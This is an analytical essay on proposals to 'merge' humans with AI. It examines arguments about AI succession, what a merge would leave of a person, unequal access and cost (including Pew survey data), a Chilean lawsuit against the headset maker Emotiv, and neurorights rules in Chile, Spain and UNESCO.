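Even if leaders who talk about merging don't want humans to disappear, such talk might make other people more willing to accept that outcome. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a theory of why ideas like this spread. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and holding both thoughts is uncomfortable. The belief that AI ought to succeed humanity appeals to them because it lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and believe that the future will be good.

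Kulveit thinks people assemble these beliefs from ideas already in circulation, such as that humans are cruel apes, that AIs are our children, or that nobody can stop progress. The essay mentions "symbiosis" and "partnership" between humans and AI as themes that chatbots promote, and treats partnership as a softer version of the succession story. The essay is not about brain implants or uploading.

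Talk of merging seems to meet Kulveit's requirements even better than open talk of succession does. Someone who builds AI and expects a merge can believe that the work is heroic and the outcome inevitable without accepting that their own children will lose their place. Altman's "the merge has begun" and Kurzweil's assurance that the machines will be us are both comforting in this way.

A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that a theory like this could discredit almost any belief. For example, people might worry about AI risk because they enjoy possessing a secret insight. Kulveit replied that successionism needs a special explanation because it doesn't help anyone predict or do anything, and almost no philosophers endorse it. That answer is reasonable for successionism, but merging is different because some of the claims for it are practical and engineers can test them,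 such as whether an implant lets people work faster with a computer.

Kulveit offered no survey or experiment showing that the word "merger" changes anyone's mind about replacement, so this remains a guess. A simple test would be to describe the same future to two groups, calling it a merger for one and a replacement for the other, and ask both whether they would accept it.

More usefully, Kulveit warns about switching from the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the ambitious claim that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good. Defenders of merging can make the same switch by moving from the claim that headsets are harmless to the claim that uploading is desirable.

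### What would have to survive?

Whether a merge replaces people depends largely on what it leaves them with.

| Form of merger | Body | Memories | Can the person go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a chatbot | Kept | Kept | Yes, though lost skills may take time to recover |
| Wearing a device that reads brain signals | Kept | Kept | Yes, by taking it off |
| Doing most of one's thinking with an AI layer | Kept | Partly outside the brain | Only by losing much of one's mind |
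| Uploading | Lost | Copied, if the scan works | No, if the scan destroys the brain |

Torres's charge fits uploading well but hardly applies to the removable device. Merge Labs' planned interface falls in between, because a user could take off the device but probably couldn't reverse the gene therapy it may require.

Keeping the whole body doesn't seem essential. Noland Arbaugh can't move his arms or legs, and nobody thinks he is less of a person for it. Memories matter more, but if Schneider is right, they aren't enough, because a copy would have them too.

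Survival may also require that people remain separate from one another. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) argues that a merge could reduce the number of persons, although people usually imagine it adding more and more minds to the world. In Greg Egan's story "Closer," two lovers swap bodies, map their brains onto each other and then fuse into one digital being. If couples did this, and then groups, the process could in principle continue until only one person was left.

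The essay's evidence is mostly science fiction, with some analogies from physics and biology, so it is little help in judging how likely this is. But the idea also appears outside fiction; in 2017, Koch listed joining several brains into one conscious mind among the benefits of implants. Every step in such a process could be voluntary, and every memory could survive, yet fewer and fewer people would be left to have them, which an argument about species leaves out.

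For humanity as a whole, the option to refuse is probably the most important condition. If people who decline to merge can live decent lives and have children who are also free to decline, present-day humanity continues beside whatever the others become. Sutton's principle of voluntary change and Altman's picture of 2035 both suggest that people could refuse. But Phoenix predicts that holdouts will eventually give in, and the option to refuse would mean little if everyone had to merge to keep a job.

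Kulveit adds that people alive today have no right to make a decision like this for everyone who comes later. If we wait, a wiser humanity could still choose some day to hand over to something else, but nobody will be left to reverse the decision if the present generation gets it wrong.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of merging can say that people have always changed along with their tools. Someone who can read and write thinks differently from someone who can't, and relies on a vast store of memory outside the body, but nobody regards literate people as a species that replaced the others. This is a good defence of headsets and chatbots, but a much weaker one of uploading, since no earlier tool required its users to leave their bodies behind. AI also differs from books, which don't have goals of their own or improve every few months while their readers stay the same.

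Musk and Altman can also say that they recommended merging because they didn't want AI to replace people, and it seems unfair to accuse them of favouring replacement for recommending something meant to prevent it. Their defence is weaker because they are also building the superintelligence that is supposed to make merging necessary. They would answer that others would build it anyway, and the defence works only if that is true.

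Some leaders' words support the charge much more than others'. Kurzweil's support it most, although he would reject it. He expects unaltered people to have a trivial share of the future, yet says that nothing human will be lost. Anyone who doesn't accept his theory of personal identity will see that as replacement. Bryan Johnson's hope for forms of consciousness "totally unrecognizable to us today" also comes close to describing replacement.

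Altman's words only partly support the idea that merger is a gentler name for replacement. He said he would love to upload his brain, and he expected humans to design their own descendants. But he never said that everyone should upload, and his later essay leaves room for people who stay as they are. Musk's bootloader posts are about replacement without a merger, so they are evidence that he was pessimistic, not that he used merger as a euphemism for replacement.

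The charge that merger is a gentler name for replacement barely applies to Sutskever and Buterin. Both want people to merge so that they keep taking part in decisions, and someone who is still making the decisions hasn't been replaced. The charge also doesn't apply to Page, if Musk quoted him correctly, or to Sutton, who doesn't need a gentler name because he is willing to say "succession."

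## Who would be able to merge?

Even if merging preserved everyone who did it, most people might never get the chance. The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the best-known version of this worry in *Homo Deus* (English edition, 2016). He feared that a small elite would upgrade their bodies and brains while most people lost their economic and political importance to machines. He also thought upgrading would be less equal than ordinary medicine, because medicine brings sick people up to a standard that everyone shares, while people who buy an upgrade often want an edge over others.

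Harari disputed the expectation that upgrades would start with the rich and then reach everyone. He argued that governments paid for mass health care in the twentieth century partly because they needed healthy soldiers and workers, and that AI may leave them needing fewer of both. But governments also pay for the care of retired people, most of whom neither work nor serve in the military but do vote. Harari's prediction therefore depends on whether ordinary people lose their political power as well as their jobs.

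In July 2026, Torres was more certain that the rich would reserve merging for themselves. Torres asked who would own the computers that uploaded minds run on, and concluded that the digital afterlife is "not for the 99.9 percent." Torres's evidence is mostly about how technology billionaires already live, with gated communities and private bunkers. Torres also cites the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who argued in 2022 that billionaires see uploading as an escape from a world they are destroying.

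Some technology leaders may well want to escape, but they also run companies, which usually earn more from billions of customers than from a few thousand. OpenAI, for example, offers its chatbot to almost anyone. High prices, long waits and inferior versions seem more likely than a refusal to sell to keep people from merging.

### When a gap in access becomes a gap in power

Advocates of merging say that people who go without it will become like house cats or fall behind. If they are right, any gap in access would also be a gap in power. By contrast, people who can't afford a yacht don't lose much when somebody else buys one.

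This makes it hard to claim, as Musk did in 2019, that merging is both necessary and optional. Nobody urgently needs to merge if people who stay as they are can still earn a living and influence their governments, and merging is hardly a free choice if they can't.

Competition at work could pressure people to merge even if no government required it. Suppose an accountant's colleagues all get implants and finish in an hour what takes her a day. Even if her employer never mentioned surgery, she would be the first to go in the next round of layoffs, so she could refuse the operation only if she could afford to lose her job.

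Making implants available to everyone could increase that pressure. Some neuroscientists and lawyers want a legal right to equal access to mental augmentation. Borbón and Borbón objected in *A Critical Perspective on NeuroRights* (2021) that such a right would create new standards at work, at school and in social life. They argued that people who didn't want to change their brains would have to do so or accept being treated as inferior. While implants are rare, the accountant competes mostly with people who don't have one either. If everyone could have one, an employer wouldn't need to accept any excuse she gave for going without.

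Some of the benefit would also cancel out. If ten people apply for one job and all ten get the same implant, nine of them still won't get the job, and all ten will have taken the risks of surgery. They would gain overall only if the implant made them better at things that don't depend on beating others, such as curing diseases or understanding the world.

### What Americans told Pew

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has twice asked the public about brain chips that would help healthy people think better. It first surveyed 4,726 people from 2 to 28 March 2016, according to Quartz's *Most Americans think technology being developed to hack our bodies*. The second survey, from 1 to 7 November 2021, had 10,260 participants from an online panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, according to Pew's *Computer chips in human brains*.

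The figures below come from two Pew Research Center reports, *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* and, for the later survey, *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022).

| Share of US adults who | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want the chip themselves | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want it | 66% | 78% |
| Expect it to increase inequality | 73% | 57% |
| Think it crosses a line and meddles with nature | 51% | 63% |

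The two columns don't show a reliable trend because Pew changed the wording, which matters most for the question about inequality. In 2016 Pew asked whether inequality would grow because only the wealthy would have implants. In 2021 it asked how widespread use of chips would affect the gap between higher- and lower-income Americans. Even assuming widespread use, 57 percent expected the gap to widen and only 10 percent expected it to narrow.

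The 2021 survey also supports the worry about pressure. Six in ten respondents, three times as many as wanted a brain chip, thought most people would feel pressure to get one if the chips became widespread.

In 2016 people were also less comfortable with the idea of more powerful implants. About 47 percent thought it appropriate for an implant to give someone abilities equal to their own best. This fell to 39 percent for abilities much better than their own best, and to 30 percent for abilities far above those of any human to date. An implant meant to help people keep up with superintelligence would fall into the last category.

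People gave these answers before ChatGPT existed and before Neuralink operated on its first patient. Pew asked about a chip that improves concentration or speeds up thinking, which is a much weaker reason for surgery than avoiding domination by machines. Someone who would refuse a chip that made them more productive might accept one to keep a say in the future. Still, the surveys give reason to doubt that people will want to merge as soon as they can.

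### The price of merging one person in a hundred

Merge Labs' planned interface may require gene therapy. Core Memory reports that making enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, "if not far more." At $300,000 each, treating 1 percent of the world's population would cost

$$82 \text{ million people} \times 300{,}000 \text{ dollars} \approx 25 \text{ trillion dollars}$$

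That is roughly a fifth of what the world produces in a year, and 99 percent of people would still be unmerged. The estimate leaves out the cost of the ultrasound device, the doctors and the AI. It also uses today's manufacturing cost for a therapy that doesn't exist yet, so the eventual figure could be very different.

Kurzweil would expect the price to fall sharply, as it did for mobile phones. The therapy's price would have to halve ten times, a thousandfold drop, to reach $300, about the price of an ordinary phone. If it halved every sixteen months, as Kurzweil says the price of computing does, this would take a little over thirteen years.

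However, nobody has shown that the price of gene therapy will fall the way the price of computer chips has. The cost of reading a person's genome did fall even faster than the cost of computing for some years. But a company has to put a treatment that permanently alters the brain through safety trials, and making the treatment a thousand times cheaper to manufacture wouldn't make the trials a thousand times cheaper.

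Even $300 would be too much for many people. *Neurorights and Mental Freedom*, an editorial about this debate, quotes Borbón and Borbón's objection that some developing countries can't yet provide basic nutrition or health care. A government that can't provide these would have better uses for its money than brain interfaces.

The comparison with phones also fails once everyone has the device. A billionaire's phone is about as good as a schoolteacher's, because there is only so much anyone can spend on a phone. But a merged person's abilities would depend partly on how much computing they could rent. The billionaire could rent a thousand times as much as the teacher, and unless extra computing stopped being useful at some point, falling prices would let both buy more without narrowing the gap between them.

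### An interface for everyone who wants one

Musk answered the fear of an elite by saying that anyone who wanted an interface could have one. He has never explained who would pay for people who can't afford one. But even if Neuralink gave its implants away, many people would turn them down.

If people worldwide felt as Americans did in 2021, about one in five, or around 1.6 billion people, would accept, and more than six billion would not. Musk's plan for billions of human-AI pairs to govern collectively would then exclude most of humanity from government, even though everyone could have joined.

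The people who refused wouldn't be a random sample either. In Pew's 2021 survey, 81 percent of highly religious Americans thought such chips crossed a line, compared with half of those with low religious commitment. About 20 percent of men and 6 percent of women thought widespread use would be good for society. If those attitudes lasted, the merged population would be less religious and more male than the rest, and its AI systems would carry out the wishes of an unrepresentative group.

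Musk could reply that people will change their minds when they see what the device can do, as they did with phones. In 2016, people who had heard of brain chips were more willing to have one than those who hadn't. But if people change their minds because those without the device can no longer find work, their willingness will reflect pressure as much as enthusiasm.

Merge Labs takes reluctance more seriously. Mikhail Shapiro told Core Memory that the company wants its technology to be non-invasive, safe and accessible enough for "as many people as possible." Avoiding surgery should help, since 53 percent of Americans in Pew's later survey said this would make brain chips more acceptable, and 59 percent said the same of being able to turn the effects on and off. An off switch wouldn't undo the gene therapy, though. The company has also published no price, and it may sincerely want wide access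 without knowing how to make the therapy cheaply.

### Does a late start matter?

In his argument about falling prices, Kurzweil assumes that it doesn't matter much if poor people have to wait. For most products he is right. Somebody who buys their first phone today gets a modern one. People who merge later might even do better than those who merge first, because the first people would have the oldest implants.

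But latecomers catch up only in what the device can do. They don't automatically get back whatever the early users gained while they were waiting. Suppose two groups start with equal savings. The early users invest with superhuman advice and earn 20 percent a year, while the others earn 3 percent. After thirteen years, the ratio of their savings is

$$\left(\frac{1.20}{1.03}\right)^{13} \approx 7.3$$

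If everybody then gets the same device and earns the same return, the early users will still have about seven times as much wealth, even though the gap in ability has closed.

The growth rates are invented, and competition among real investors would probably reduce the advantage. A government could also tax the early users and share the proceeds, as Altman proposed in 2021 for the profits of AI. Power is harder to redistribute. Early users might own the companies that make the device, write the rules on who may have it, or control the weapons. To correct the imbalance, a government would have to act while it was still stronger than the early users.

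A long wait is therefore most dangerous if merging works as well as its supporters hope. A delay of thirteen years hardly matters if an implant only lets people type faster, but even thirteen months might be too long if it lets a small group understand and direct superintelligent machines.

### Who owns the other end of the link?

Even if everyone had equal access to implants, they would still not be equal to whoever runs the AI that the implants connect to. A Chilean court case shows how this kind of inequality can arise even with a simple device. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought the Insight, a headset that the American company Emotiv sells to record the brain's electrical activity. To use it, he had to open an account on the company's cloud and accept its terms. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026) write in *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos*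 that he couldn't export the recordings of his own brain because he had the free licence.

Girardi sued Emotiv, which answered that he had consented by accepting its terms and could withdraw at any time. The company also said it stored the data securely and without his name. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to assess the headset. The judges distinguished informed consent from merely accepting a contract that the customer has no power to negotiate.

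Girardi could do without his headset, but someone who did half their thinking through a similar account would be in a much weaker position. The company could raise its price, reduce the service or close the account, and the customer would be bargaining over part of their own mind. It could also keep its best AI for itself. If a few companies ran the AI for everybody, implants could strengthen the monopoly Musk wanted them to prevent.

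People would be less dependent on an AI provider if they could run the AI on their own computers, or move their data and settings to another provider. This is a good reason to take seriously Vitalik Buterin's call for open-source brain interfaces. If people ran the AI themselves, nobody could switch off part of their mind because of an unpaid bill, though they would still be unequal because some would have better computers.

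### What the rules cover

Girardi had also helped write the law the court relied on, an amendment to Chile's constitution that he proposed with four other senators. It took effect in October 2021. *Ley Núm. 21.383* (Diario Oficial, 2021) requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It leaves the conditions for using technology on people to later legislation, which must give special protection to brain activity and information from it.

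The amendment protects people from unwanted access to their brains, but it doesn't give anyone a right to an implant or mention enhancement. Intxaurtieta Zubizarreta (2024), in *Privacidad mental y equidad en la aumentación cognitiva*, found the omission striking because equal access had been one of the main demands of campaigners for such laws. A separate Chilean bill, before Congress since 2021, does cover equal access, but it was still pending when he wrote.

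Intxaurtieta Zubizarreta rejected both a free market in enhancement and a total ban. He suggested that committees of experts from several fields consider each person's situation, the risks and the purpose of the procedure. This might work for a few hundred unusual operations a year. If millions of people wanted to merge, the committees would either approve nearly everyone or become very powerful, because they would decide who could keep up.

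Spain's national bioethics committee went further in 2021 and asked for a ban on all neurotechnology without a medical purpose. A ban would protect the accountant from her colleagues' implants, but not from an AI that could do her job alone. Rich people could also travel to a country with looser rules to get implants.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has tried to set a common standard. Its 194 member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to a guide by three of UNESCO's national commissions, the recommendation rules out explicit and implicit coercion. Workers must be free to opt in and out at any time. Healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance, which would exclude the early implants Alexandr Wang seems to have in mind for his children.

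The recommendation calls on states to make useful neurotechnology available regardless of income or location, especially for health. For enhancement, it calls on them only to make sure that their own laws don't worsen inequality, which is a much smaller commitment than providing it to everyone.

The ban on coercion may be hard to apply. *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a law firm's summary on Inside Privacy, reports that under the framework states should prohibit even indirect pressure on people to use enhancement. A court could punish an employer who ordered the accountant to have an implant. But her employer only prefers faster workers, as employers always have. To remove the pressure this puts on her, a government would have to stop companies from rewarding the extra work that implants make possible, or guarantee a decent income to people who refuse them.

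States should also prohibit enhancement that undermines equal opportunity. Taken literally, this would rule out the usual way for implants to become cheap, in which rich customers buy the first ones and prices fall afterwards. A government could avoid this problem by paying for the early devices and distributing them by lottery, or by keeping them off the market until it could offer them to everyone. Either policy would be expensive or slow, and a government that believed Musk's warnings would worry about countries that moved faster.

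The recommendation isn't legally binding, so it can't settle that worry. According to Inside Privacy, it could still influence later laws, as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI helped inspire the European Union's AI Act. Governments have some time to write such laws, since nobody yet sells an implant that healthy people would need in order to keep up with others.
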